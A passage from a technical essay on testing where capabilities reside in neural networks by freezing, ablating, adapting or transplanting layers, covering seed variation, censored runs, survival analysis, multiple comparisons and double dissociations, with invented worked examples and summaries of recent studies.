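How strongly the runs correlate probably depends on when they separate. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained copies of image networks with all training randomness held fixed, and slightly disturbed one copy. Changing a single weight at the start of training led the copies to different solutions. The same disturbances had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. They compared the finished networks rather than their acquisition times, but their result suggests that pairing helps least when a freeze starts at step 0, as Billa's did.

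Paired runs with the same seed can also disagree because of rounding. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer of 11,856 weights to give the last digit of the sum of two digits. Ootani ran 300 seeds twice, once with one processor thread and once with four. The number of threads affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so the rounding. The model learned the task in 74 runs with one thread and 81 with four, but the outcome differed for 49 seeds, of which 21 succeeded only with one thread and 28 only with four.

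McNemar's test is the proper test for such yes-or-no pairs, and it uses only the pairs that disagree. Here it gave p = 0.39, so a split at least this uneven would occur 39% of the time if the thread count had no effect on the success rate. The 95% interval for the change in that rate ran from −6.9 to +2.2 percentage points. Yet any of the 49 seeds, taken alone, would have made it look as if the thread count determines whether the model learns. Ootani had suspected such an effect from single runs.

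Researchers can measure this background variation by adding a second control run to each pair. The second control starts from the same checkpoint as the first and differs only in something that should not matter, such as the thread count or a tiny change to one weight. The differences between the two controls show how large a "delay" can arise with nothing frozen.

Several frozen runs from one checkpoint show only what happens from that checkpoint, so they can't replace runs from several seeds. Li (2026), in *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD*, continued each trained network along 32 paths per condition but had only three or four independent training seeds. Li therefore treats the 95% ranges as descriptions of those runs, not as confidence intervals for training in general.

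Intervals are also useful when every run agrees. If freezing delays a capability in ten seeds out of ten, the true proportion could still be as low as 69%, as *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) notes for a similar result. For three seeds out of three, it could be as low as 29%.

### Five pairs, one of them censored

Suppose a researcher repeats the invented addition experiment with five seeds, training each run for at most 40,000 steps. In the fifth pair, the frozen run has not learned three-digit addition by step 40,000.

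| Pair | Control run | Layer 3 frozen | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,000 | 19,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 21,000 | 24,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 19,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 24,000 | 28,000 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 20,000 | not by 40,000 | more than 20,000 |

The conclusion depends on what the researcher does with the fifth pair:

| Treatment of pair 5 | Estimated delay | Interval | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
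| Drop it | Mean 2,500 | 400 to 4,600 (95%) | A small, reliable delay |
| Enter the frozen run as 40,000 | Mean 6,000 | −3,800 to 15,800 (95%) | No clear effect |
| Keep it as "more than 20,000" | Median 3,000 | 1,000 to an unknown upper limit (94%) | A delay in every pair, possibly a very long one |

Dropping the pair removes the longest delay, which makes the estimate too low and makes it look more precise than it is. *Constructed Reality, Contested Priors* (2026) keeps its censored runs for this reason.

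Entering 40,000 raises the mean, but it raises the standard deviation even more, so the interval now includes zero even though all five frozen runs were late. The mean of 6,000 still measures the extra time without the skill during the first 40,000 steps, which is the restricted mean described earlier. But the usual interval for a mean is unreliable here because it assumes that the delays roughly follow a bell curve.

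The third treatment uses only what the researcher knows. The median is 3,000 whether the fifth delay is 20,001 steps or infinite. A sign test also needs only the direction of each delay. If freezing had no effect, each pair would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance that all five would agree is

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%

This is suggestive but does not meet the conventional 5% threshold, which this test cannot reach with only five pairs. A sixth pair in the same direction would lower the figure to 3.1%.

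### Analysing runs that end at different times

In the example, the only censored run reached the full budget, but runs may also stop earlier, such as when a machine crashes. Medical researchers have long had the same problem with patients who leave a study, and they handle it with time-to-event analysis, also called survival analysis. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) introduces these methods.

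The Kaplan–Meier curve mentioned earlier starts at 1 and drops each time one or more runs acquire the capability:

new S = old S × (1 − d/n)

where S is the height of the curve, d is the number of runs that acquire the capability at that step and n is the number that were still running without it just before. Suppose the fifth frozen run had crashed at step 22,000. S falls to 4/5 at step 19,000, then to 4/5 × 3/4 = 60% at step 20,000. The crash leaves S unchanged but reduces the number of runs under observation to two. When one of them learns addition at step 24,000, S falls to 60% × 1/2 = 30%. Dropping the crashed run altogether would have given 25%, and counting it as still unable to add would have given 40%.

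This calculation assumes that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how soon it would have learned. That holds if runs crash at random, but not if a researcher stops the ones that look hopeless. The curve has no well-defined mean if the longest run is censored, as *Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations* (2020) points out, so a median or a restricted mean is safer.

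The log-rank test compares two such curves. Each time a run acquires the capability, the test calculates how many acquisitions to expect in each group if freezing made no difference. It then compares the expected total for each group with the observed total. On the original five pairs, it gives p ≈ 0.14, which is weaker evidence than the sign test's 0.0625, because the log-rank test treats the ten runs as unrelated and ignores the pairing.

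With more pairs, a Cox model stratified by pair is an alternative. It compares the rates at which frozen and control runs acquire the capability within each pair. *Twins Discordant for Parkinson's Disease* uses this model to compare the survival of affected twins with that of their unaffected co-twins. In one subgroup, only affected twins died. The ordinary method gives no finite estimate in such a case, so the study used Firth's method, a corrected version. The researcher would need a correction such as this in the addition example, because every control run learned first.

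### Testing many blocks, times and tasks

A test at the 5% level finds an effect in one case out of 20 on average when there is none. Billa's table compares two frozen layers on eight tasks, which makes 16 comparisons. If these were independent and freezing did nothing, the chance of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

Testing all three difficulty levels would give 48 comparisons and raise the chance of at least one false positive to 91%. A sweep of 200 combinations of block, freeze time and skill would produce about ten false positives on average.

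The comparisons are not fully independent if the frozen runs of each seed share one control. A control that happens to learn unusually slowly makes every freeze of that seed look less harmful, or even helpful. Results for several blocks or tasks can then agree only because they share that control.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons, so 16 comparisons give a limit of about 0.3%. It remains valid when the results are related, though it can be stricter than necessary. If all pairs agree, a sign test needs six pairs to pass the ordinary 5% limit, ten after correction for 16 comparisons, and 13 after correction for 200. Colak, Ozen and colleagues (2017), in *Pairwise Multiple Comparison Adjustment Procedure for Survival Functions with Right-Censored Data*, offer a less strict correction for log-rank tests that accounts for the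 relationships between comparisons.

Running ten or more seeds is practical for a small model. Billa estimates that a minimal reproduction with the two-layer model takes about one GPU-hour. At that rate, twenty seeds, each with one control run and two frozen runs, would take about 60 GPU-hours, compared with 231 for the whole study.

For larger models, researchers can save compute by searching first and testing afterwards. They run the sweep with a few seeds, pick the most promising combination of block, freeze time and capability, and test only that combination with new seeds. The new results need no correction for the earlier search. They should also give a less biased estimate of the delay, because chance usually inflates the largest delay in a sweep.

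## Comparing one block with the others

A delay that appears consistently across ten seeds may still have little to do with which block was frozen. Freezing layer 3 of the four-layer addition model stops training from updating about a quarter of the weights, and freezing any other quarter might slow learning just as much. To learn something about layer 3 itself, a researcher has to show selectivity, meaning that the freeze harms three-digit addition more than matched freezes of other blocks do, and more than it harms other capabilities.

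### The comparisons a single freeze needs

The most useful comparison is to freeze another block of the same size, at the same step and with the same seeds. If freezing layer 3 delays addition by 11,000 steps and freezing layer 2 delays it by 10,000, the loss of trainable weights probably explains most of both delays. If freezing layer 2 delays it by only 1,000 steps, the number of frozen weights cannot explain the difference between the delays.

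A comparison block should be the same size as the suspected one and, where there is a choice, its weights should have changed about as much in the control run. Freezing a block whose weights barely changed in that run has almost no effect, so it makes the comparison too lenient. The researcher should also report how much each block's weights changed in the control run.

The researcher can also freeze a random quarter of the weights in every layer. The model then loses as many trainable weights as it would from freezing a whole layer, but every layer can still change, so the restriction is probably milder. A long delay would show that the model is short of trainable weights in general, but a short delay would leave open whether freezing any whole layer causes trouble. This test therefore cannot replace freezing layer 2.

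Measuring a second capability, such as sorting, requires no extra runs, only the wider testing recommended earlier. Studies that remove parts of finished models already make a similar comparison. According to *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026), researchers usually validate a "capability region" by showing that removing it harms the target capability but leaves general language ability largely intact.

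The last comparison turns the experiment around: train only layer 3 and freeze everything else. Together with the original freeze, it has four possible outcomes:

| | Model learns when only layer 3 trains | Model does not learn when only layer 3 trains |
|---|---|---|
| **Model learns with layer 3 frozen** | Either route works | The other layers can do the learning, and layer 3 alone cannot |
| **Model does not learn with layer 3 frozen** | Layer 3 has to change, and its change is enough | Layer 3 has to change, but other layers have to change too |

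Each entry holds only for the checkpoint, data and settings tested. The top-left outcome can occur. Peng and colleagues found that any one of their groups of weights could learn depth-first search on its own, although the groups differed in accuracy even when matched in size.

### Double dissociation

Suppose a researcher freezes layer 3 or layer 2 of the addition model and also tracks how soon the model learns to sort. These delays, in steps, are invented:

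| | Delay in three-digit addition | Delay in sorting |
|---|---|---|
| **Layer 3 frozen** | 11,000 | 200 |
| **Layer 2 frozen** | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Freezing layer 3 harms addition more than freezing layer 2 does, and the reverse is true for sorting. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

The top row alone would be much weaker evidence. Addition might simply be more sensitive than sorting to any disturbance. Adding layer 2 to the comparison does not necessarily help. If freezing it had delayed addition by 1,000 steps and sorting by about 20, two general facts would explain the whole table: addition is 55 times as sensitive as sorting, and freezing layer 3 is 11 times as disruptive as freezing layer 2. In symbols,

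delay = (disruptiveness of the freeze) × (sensitivity of the capability)

The actual table cannot fit this formula, because whichever freeze is more disruptive should cause the longer delay in both columns.

Even with a double dissociation, both capabilities might also need changes in layers 1 and 4, so the result does not divide the network into an addition part and a sorting part. The pattern may also depend on when the freeze starts, since the changes that addition needs in layer 2 might have happened before step 2,000. The researcher also has to test two differences, because the difference within each column must exceed the variation between seeds.

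A freeze can also help one capability and harm another. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter found an equivalent effect with ablation in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026). They searched three language models of about 3 billion weights each for sets of up to three attention heads whose removal improves a task, and tested each chosen set on new examples. Removing one such set raised SmolLM3's arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5%. Gains on most other tasks were between 1 and 3 percentage points.

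To show how training could produce a harmful head, Nguyen and colleagues analysed a small attention model with two tasks. The model should ignore an input U, which is 1 or −1 at random, on task A and multiply it by a number a on task B. If it multiplies U by w in both tasks, the squared error from this source is w² on task A and (a − w)² on task B. Training equally on both gives w = a/2 and an error of a²/4 on each. They prove that training concentrates the conflicting input in particular heads. If removing those heads sets w to 0, the error on task A disappears and the error on task B rises to a². The trained value of w was the best compromise between the tasks, and the removal only shifts it in favour of task A. It is unknown whether the heads in the real language models work this way.

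### Low and middle layers in a French language model

Touchent and de la Clergerie made two of these comparisons in their 22-layer model. They froze a second group of layers, and they froze the suspected group at a different time. The detour into next-word prediction covered 10 billion tokens of biomedical text, and the return to masked-word prediction covered another billion. The baseline model had no detour. The scores are F1 averaged over eight tasks. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of the correct items that it finds.

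| Training on biomedical text | Mean F1 | Share of the detour's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Masked words throughout | 58.9 | none |
| Next-word detour, nothing frozen | 61.6 | all |
| Layers 0–7 frozen during the detour | 59.3 | 15% |
| Layers 8–14 frozen during the detour | 61.2 | 85% |
| Layers 0–7 frozen after the detour | 61.2 | 85% |

The number of frozen weights is unlikely to explain the 1.9-point difference between the low and middle layers, since there were eight low layers and seven middle ones. Freezing the middle layers was also a real restriction, because they changed heavily from the starting checkpoint whichever task the model trained on. Looking only for the layers that changed most would not have singled out the low ones, which stood out only when the researchers compared models trained with and without the detour.

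The last row suggests that the low layers had to change during the detour but could stay fixed afterwards. But the later freeze covered only a tenth as much training, so it had less chance to do harm.

Touchent and de la Clergerie conclude that low-layer changes are necessary for the benefit and middle-layer changes are not. However, they never froze the last seven layers, 15 to 21, so changes there might be just as necessary as those in the low layers.

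A larger gap is that they did not freeze the low layers in the baseline. Before any biomedical training, the model scored 56.7. Ordinary training added 2.2 points, and training with the detour added 4.9, or 2.6 with the low layers frozen. The detour may have its special effect in the low layers. But those layers may also matter for learning biomedical text by any method, in which case freezing them would have lowered the baseline too. The first explanation would be much stronger if the baseline stayed near 58.9 with layers 0 to 7 frozen.

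The statistics are also less firm than nine seeds suggest. The seeds varied the evaluation on each task, not the biomedical training, so they cannot show how much a second training run would have differed. And a p-value of 0.25 for the low-layer freeze against the baseline does not establish that the two scores are equal. (The researchers froze layers by zeroing gradients, which can let weights drift, although they describe the frozen weights as unchanged.)

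All three freezes used the smaller French model, where the detour helped most. The detour's gain was 1.2 points in a larger French model and 0.3 to 0.8 in English ones, so the freezing result may not hold for those models.

### Why copying the low layers failed

The transplants described earlier count against the idea that the benefit is located in the low layers, even if those layers have to change. The two models differed by 7.1 points on the diagnosis task. Copying layers 0 to 7 changed the weaker model's score by −0.9, copying layers 8 to 14 by +2.5, and copying layers 15 to 21 by −0.4.

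These effects add up to 1.2 points, but copying all three groups and the embedding at once would recreate the model with the detour and gain the full 7.1. Most of the benefit therefore depends on copying the layers together. Dividing the model by component gave a similar result. Copying all the attention parts gained 1.1 points, and copying all the feed-forward parts gained 2.5.

The two-weight network from the first section, which starts at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3 and should output 12, shows how this can happen. Suppose two copies of it learn separately. In the first, only w₁ changes, to 4, and the output is 12. In the second, only w₂ changes, to 5, and the output is 10. All of the first copy's learning happened in w₁, but its new value gives the right output only when w₂ is 3. If we transplant it into the second copy, the output becomes 4 × 5 = 20, which is further from 12 than either copy's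 original output.

The copied low layers may have failed for the same reason. Saying that the benefit is "located in the low layers" may mean that those layers have to change for it to appear, or that copying them into another network transfers it. The freezing experiment supports the first meaning, and the transplant showed no sign of the second.

The transplant was a severe test, though. The researchers scored the hybrids by training a simple classifier on their fixed activations, so the mismatched layers could not adapt to each other. They scored the frozen models after training on each task. The two original models scored 63.4 and 67.4 on the diagnosis task after such training, but 32.8 and 39.9 with the simple classifier. A gentler transplant would copy the low layers, keep them frozen and train the upper layers for a while. It would need a control that gets the same extra training without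 the copied layers.

### Training one region and freezing the rest

Researchers who work with large models usually carry out the converse test with adapters. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W + BA

Only B and A train. By attaching adapters to some layers and not to others, a researcher can choose which layers learn.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used this method to study whether a model can describe its learned preferences. They trained models to choose between two items, such as hotels or washing machines, on behalf of 100 invented characters, each with hidden weights on five attributes, such as price and noise. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to state how heavily it weighted each attribute, which it had never been trained to do. They defined faithfulness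 as the correlation between these reports and the weights they inferred from the model's choices.

Qwen3-14B, a model with 40 layers, learned to make the choices when every layer had an adapter, but its reports were not faithful. The reports became much more faithful when only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers were trained. The model also made good choices under this restriction, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between the inferred weights and the intended ones.

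Training fewer layers also leaves the adapter with fewer trainable weights, which alone might have improved faithfulness. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues froze the first layers instead. Training the last 20 layers involves as many weights as training the first 20, but faithfulness was about zero, as it was when they trained only the last 15, 10 or 5. When they trained the last 25 to 35, it was negative, meaning the reports tended to contradict the choices. Having fewer trainable weights therefore does not explain the improvement.

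Freezing layers in this experiment produced an ability that the fully trainable model did not have. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model's existing machinery for describing things can use preferences only if they are stored in early enough layers. When every layer is trainable, training may store them too late in the network.

Evidence from the larger Qwen3-32B fits this account. At step 1,000, its choices were good but its faithfulness was only 0.25. By step 3,000, faithfulness had risen to 0.83. When the researchers removed adapter layers one after another, the later checkpoint responded five to six layers earlier than the first, as expected if the preferences had moved towards the input.

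Every run used the same training seed, and the error ranges measure variation between characters, not between runs. The neighbouring settings (10, 15 and 20 layers) gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the finding came from a lucky run. The result shows that learning in the early layers can be enough for faithful reports in this model. It does not show that ordinary training puts preferences in those layers, and in the fully trainable 14B model, training apparently did not.

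Training only a suspected region can also work in one model and fail in others. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained AI agents on human corrections to the agents' behaviour, updating either all layers or only a part that earlier analysis had picked out. In Qwen, training only that part reduced the need for human intervention by 84 to 86% in all three seeds and left general ability unchanged. It failed in four other model families. Two collapsed, one gradually lost behaviour it should have kept, and one gave unstable results.

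### Adding capacity at a chosen place

Researchers can also use an adapter to test where adding a little capacity repairs a fault. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) calls such a test lesion-and-rescue. The "lesion" is a weakness that the model already has, and the procedure removes nothing.

The models in this study take images and text. Some of them classify images well without help and get worse when the prompt includes correctly labelled examples. To test whether a model can learn from the examples at all, Rostami replaced the class names with arbitrary words. Qwen2-VL-2B then did little better than guessing among the four classes. Rostami froze the model, attached adapters to one region at a time, trained them for 150 steps and tested the model again with 16 examples in the prompt:

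| Region with adapters | Accuracy on simple shapes | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Connector between image and language parts | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Early third of the language layers | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Middle third | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Late third | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| All language layers | 0.94 | 0.65 |

The early and late regions had similar numbers of adapted matrices (70 and 63), so capacity does not explain the gap between them. The connector had far fewer, yet adapting it helped about as much as adapting all the layers.

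The score of 0.08 needs cautious interpretation because it is below the 0.25 expected from guessing. Rostami argues that adapting the late layers makes the fault worse. However, the paper's equation gives the training target as the arbitrary word, while its description of the procedure gives it as the true class name. An adapter that had learned to print true class names would score close to zero on this test regardless of where the fault was. The same late adapter scored 0.00 on shapes with no examples in the prompt, which fits that explanation.

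The order of the regions was less clear in other models. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the late adapter reached 0.59 on photographs and the best adapter, in the middle layers, reached 0.77. In InternVL3-2B, the corresponding scores were 0.19 and 0.73, with more variation between seeds. Rostami also tried to create the fault in a healthy model by training the same region, but the effect was weak and diffuse.

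So the test shows where added capacity can repair the model, but the fault may have arisen elsewhere. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) draws this distinction for a related test. The study used an intervention that helps models combine two skills, and restricted it to one third of the layers at a time. In a model with 7 billion weights, intervening on the first, second and last third improved performance by 43.7, 4.3 and 0.5 percentage points respectively. Intervening on all layers improved it by 89.3 points, much more than the sum of the three. The first third is clearly the best single third to intervene on, but these figures don't show where the unmodified model goes wrong.

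Rostami's study also contains a real double dissociation, in accuracy instead of delay. In one experiment, adapters trained on shapes had to help the model learn new labels for photographs from 16 examples. In another, adapters had to learn five image-classification tasks one after another and retain them all:

| Region with adapters | Learning new labels from examples in the prompt | Average accuracy after five tasks in sequence |
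|---|---|---|
| Connector, early and middle layers | 0.71 | 0.668 |
| Late layers | 0.31 | 0.717 |

Neither region is better in general. However, their sizes differed in the five-task experiment, where the first region had 6.4 million trainable weights and the second had 3.0 million. A smaller adapter may disturb old tasks less, so part of the late layers' advantage in that experiment could come from having fewer trainable weights. A random 3-million-weight subset of the first region would have been a useful control.

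### Where a capability runs and where to train it

In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend freezing a model's deep layers and training its shallow ones, even though they interpret the deep layers as the place where the model carries out the task. They converted the activations after each layer of several Qwen3 models into predictions of the next word. The largest changes in the probability of the model's eventual answer occurred mainly in deep layers. The early layers reacted more erratically when the researchers blanked out the examples in the prompt.

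They then trained three versions of Qwen3-0.6B on 262 billion tokens of Chinese text, and tested them on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions:

| Layers trained | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.6% | 25.1% |
| Deep half | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| Shallow half | 29.4% | 28.3% |

The two halves are matched in size, at about 0.3 billion weights each, and the shallow half did better on both tests. But the questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and two of the three versions barely did better than that. The reported standard deviation of zero comes from evaluating the same models five times, which had to give identical answers, so it doesn't show how much scores would vary between training runs. The main comparison also leaves out the model before this training. If that model scored higher, the shallow half was only the least harmful place to train. The study gives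 reason to doubt that the layers that carry out a task are the best ones to train, but it only weakly supports always training the shallow half.

The best-known evidence on this question comes from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the study of stored facts mentioned earlier. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations at a few layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model. They also edited each fact at several layers, one layer at a time, to make the model give a false answer.

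Tracing a fact to particular layers did little to predict where editing it would succeed. At layer 6, a standard place for such edits, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. This may be partly because success had little room to vary, since edits scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last. The finding also held for other measures of success, including whether an edit carried over to rephrased sentences.

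Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that training happens to use some of them. They also tried editing tasks designed to resemble tracing more closely. Even in the most favourable one, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Later work mostly agrees, with exceptions. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports that training almost any component in any layer changes facts with near-perfect success. Successfully editing a fact at one layer is therefore not evidence that the fact was stored there. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that whether tracing predicts where edits succeed depends on the model. In the Dream model, different tracing methods agreed closely, but their correlation with edit success was only 0.33.

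Choosing layers by tracing helped edits generalise in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). On a detailed test of generalisation, the traced layers scored 75.0 and the last three layers scored 70.9. However, the traced layers scored lower, 17.4 against 19.8, on a detailed test of whether edits left other knowledge unchanged. The last three layers are only one alternative, and a full comparison would include layers from the rest of the network that tracing had not picked.

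All of these studies lack an independent record of where the model stores a fact, so checking one localisation method against another shows only whether the two agree. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing which weights will store certain knowledge before the model is trained on it. Researchers could check a freezing protocol in a similar way, by building a small model in which only one known block can learn some capability and then testing whether the comparisons between blocks identify that block.

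## What it means when the capability arrives late

Suppose a researcher has made these comparisons for the addition model. With layer 3 frozen from step 2,000 onwards, the model masters three-digit sums at step 31,000 instead of step 20,000. The delay is larger than the variation between seeds, and matched freezes of other layers cause much shorter delays. Under these conditions, the model can learn the sums without changing layer 3 after step 2,000, but it learns them faster when layer 3 can change.

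If the freeze is temporary, a late success may be weaker evidence that the capability can develop without changes to the frozen layer. If the researcher unfreezes layer 3 at step 10,000 and the capability arrives at step 31,000, the layer had 21,000 steps to change, and that change may have been essential.

The length of a delay, like the speed of recovery after a reset, depends on how hard the missing change was to replace, but it does not show how the network replaced it.

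### Five explanations for a delay

At least five explanations can fit the same delay, and more than one may be true at once.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Another part learned the job | Remove the frozen block from the late-learning model | The capability survives |
| The rest adapted around the frozen block and still uses it | Remove the frozen block from the late-learning model | The capability collapses, while unrelated skills hold up better |
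| All learning slowed | Time unrelated capabilities in both runs | They are late by a similar proportion |
| A prerequisite came late | Time the prerequisite in both runs, then supply it to the frozen run | It is late by about as many steps as the capability, and supplying it removes most of the delay |
| Learning waited for the block's release | Repeat the freeze with several lengths | Each extra step of freezing adds about one step of delay |

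Suppose the late-learning addition model scores 98% on three-digit sums. If it still scores 96% without layer 3, other layers can compute the sums. The researcher can then look for blocks whose removal lowers this model's accuracy more than the control model's. If layer 4 is one of these blocks, freezing layers 3 and 4 together should delay learning much more than freezing layers 2 and 3 together.

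If accuracy falls to 4% instead, the model probably still uses layer 3, although the layer has learned nothing since step 2,000. As with any ablation, the collapse may partly reflect general damage. Mean ablation is a useful second test because, if accuracy recovers, the later layers needed only the constant part of layer 3's output.

The rest of a network can make good use of a block that was never trained. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) froze transformers' query and key weights, which determine where each head attends, at their random starting values. The models still formed the circuits they needed to look up information in the prompt, and they solved several lookup tasks about as well as fully trained models. A version with the attention scores fixed at random values failed these tasks. When only the query and key weights are frozen, the scores can still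 change as the rest of the network learns to supply different inputs. On harder retrieval problems, the models with frozen query and key weights deteriorated sooner than ordinary ones.

To test for a general slowdown, the researcher should count steps from the start of the freeze. From that point, three-digit addition took 1.6 times as long to learn in the frozen run as in the control run (29,000 steps instead of 18,000). If the freeze slowed all learning equally, a skill that the control run acquires at step 7,000 should arrive at about step 10,000 in the frozen run.

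The researcher can also match the two runs by progress instead of by step. To do this, the researcher measures the loss on everything except addition and finds when the frozen run reaches the control run's loss at step 20,000. If this happens at about step 31,000, the model learned addition when its general progress would predict. If it happens at step 21,000, the delay is mostly specific to addition.

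### Late prerequisites

A model learning arithmetic may have to represent which column each digit belongs to before it can learn to carry. If freezing layer 3 delays this representation by 10,000 steps and carrying by 11,000, most of the delay in carrying probably arose before the model began learning to carry. A probe trained on the activations can show when the representation appears.

Another test is to start the freeze after the marks have appeared, but it is weak because later freezes usually cause shorter delays anyway. A better test is to supply the marks artificially in the frozen run. If carrying then arrives on time, the frozen layer mattered because of the marks.

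How much a missing prerequisite delays learning depends on the task. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, trained small transformers to report whether the sum of several bits was odd or even. Knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer, so a model gets no reward for a partial solution. Dong first taught models to use some of the bits, then measured how long they took to learn the full task. A five-bit task with three bits still to learn took 1.19 to 1.37 times as long as a three-bit task learned from scratch. Learning time therefore depended mainly on how many parts were missing and much less on the size of the finished circuit.

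Dong estimated that each missing part multiplied the wait in this task by at least 11. In the Pythia language models, the corresponding factor for one kind of circuit was only about 1.26. A very long delay from one missing prerequisite may therefore occur only in tasks that give no partial credit.

A skill that usually comes first is not necessarily a prerequisite for the next. In the Alchemy model, early freezes delayed the last skill (choosing the correct half) more than the one before it (choosing the right stone), so waiting for the stone skill cannot explain the whole delay and may not explain any of it. When Saha and colleagues hid the starting stone's reward during testing, the model was better at choosing the half than the stone. In another version of the task, where the model had to infer the effect of one potion from sequences of five, it learned the two later skills in reverse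 order in some failed runs.

### Waiting for release

If a freeze stops all progress towards a capability and does no lasting harm, the capability should arrive late by exactly the length of the freeze. A researcher could freeze layer 3 for 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 steps in separate runs, keeping the learning rate constant. Delays of about the same lengths would mean that the network made no progress towards the capability during the freeze. Shorter delays would mean that the other blocks made some progress in the meantime. Longer delays would mean that the freeze left the network in a worse position to learn.

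Saha and colleagues never released the frozen layers in their Alchemy experiments, so the delays there cannot come from waiting for a release. Billa's freezes lasted only 1,000 steps, so the delays can be compared with the length of the freeze. The control run learned copying at step 800, and the run with a frozen output layer learned it at step 1,300. If the freeze had paused learning completely, copying would have been expected at step 1,800. Some useful learning probably took place during the freeze, although the learning rate was higher after the release than before it, which may also have shortened the delay. Addition was delayed by 14,000 steps, far longer than the freeze, but the unfrozen runs differed too much for this to be good evidence of lasting harm.

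The model passed the threshold for comparing numbers at step 900, while the output layer was still frozen. But the threshold was only 50%, and if the numbers are random, a model that always answers "less" scores almost 50% on three-digit comparisons. Passing it therefore doesn't clearly show that the model learned the task before the release. Parity has the same problem, since guessing "odd" or "even" is right half the time. To tell whether a capability arrived before the release, a researcher needs a threshold well above chance.

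A network can make progress during a freeze even when its score stays flat. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, trained small networks to reproduce the outputs of another network, the teacher, which responded to only some directions in the input. Freezing every layer after the first kept the loss almost flat, but the first layer continued to align with those directions. When Kumar unfroze the later layers, the loss began to fall again. The effect depended on an unusual optimiser, a version of Muon whose step length does not shrink with the gradient, and adding momentum disrupted the effect in these networks. The result is still a reason to examine the activations before concluding that nothing happened during the freeze.

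The rest of the network can instead become less able to learn. Dong trained Pythia models on plain text for different lengths of time before adding repeated passages from which they could learn to continue a pattern. The longer a model had trained without these passages, the longer it took to learn from them, and past a certain point it did not learn at all. Resetting the query and key weights restored learning in all six runs, while resetting the value weights restored it in none. Dong withheld data rather than freezing blocks, but a long freeze could have a similar effect if the other blocks become specialized for other functions in the meantime.

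### Training with one attention head instead of eight

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) gives the clearest demonstration that a part can speed up learning without being necessary. Its experiments trained transformers with two attention layers, eight heads in each layer and no feed-forward parts. Each problem contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again, which the model had to label. The labels changed at random between problems, so the model could not memorise them and had to find the answer in the prompt. Using examples in the prompt without changing the weights is called in-context learning.

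The model solved the problems with an induction circuit, which spans both layers. At each label's position, a head in the first layer attends to the preceding character and copies information about it. The induction head, in the second layer, then attends from the final character to the label with matching information and copies that label to the output.

For a long time, the model picked one of the two labels in the prompt and was right about 50% of the time. Its accuracy then rose abruptly, eventually reaching 99.99%. By the end, all eight second-layer heads behaved like induction heads to some degree.

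The researchers first removed one second-layer head at a time from the trained model. Removing the strongest, Head 3, lowered the score by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. They then kept only one second-layer head at a time. The model scored 98% with only Head 3 and 75% with only Head 2. It also scored about 98% with the seven heads other than Head 3, so those heads could make up for its loss, and the small drop from removing Head 3 understated what it could do.

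Next, the researchers tested whether the model needed all eight second-layer heads to learn the task. They retrained it from the same initial weights with all but one of these heads removed throughout training, and repeated this for each head. Every model learned the task almost perfectly, but the abrupt improvement came later than in the full model. With Head 3 and any one other head, the loss curve was close to the full model's, so most of the benefit of having eight heads came from having a second one.

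In these runs, the active head must have done the second layer's work by itself, because the removed heads contributed nothing. However, the researchers removed the heads' activity rather than freezing their weights. Seven frozen heads would have kept writing to the residual stream, and the rest of the model might have learned to use their output or had to compensate for it. Freezing the heads could therefore delay the capability more or less than removing them did.

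How fast a head learned alone only partly predicted its role in the full model. Head 3 learned fastest alone and was also the first to emerge in the full model, which would fit a race between the heads to solve the task. But Head 1, which emerged second, was the third slowest alone. The researchers suggest that Head 3's presence may have helped Head 1 to learn.

A later paper, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), studies a similar task in an even smaller model, with one head per layer, and explains why one layer is not enough. Before the first layer acts, a label and the later copy of its character share no information, so the model cannot match them. Although heads in the second layer can replace each other, none of them can do the first layer's work.

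### Three subcircuits that depend on each other

To find out why accuracy rose abruptly, the researchers clamped individual steps of the induction circuit at their ideal values throughout training. For example, they forced a head to attend entirely to the correct label and observed how the model learned the remaining steps.

| Steps supplied by clamping | Steps left to learn | Course of learning |
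|---|---|---|
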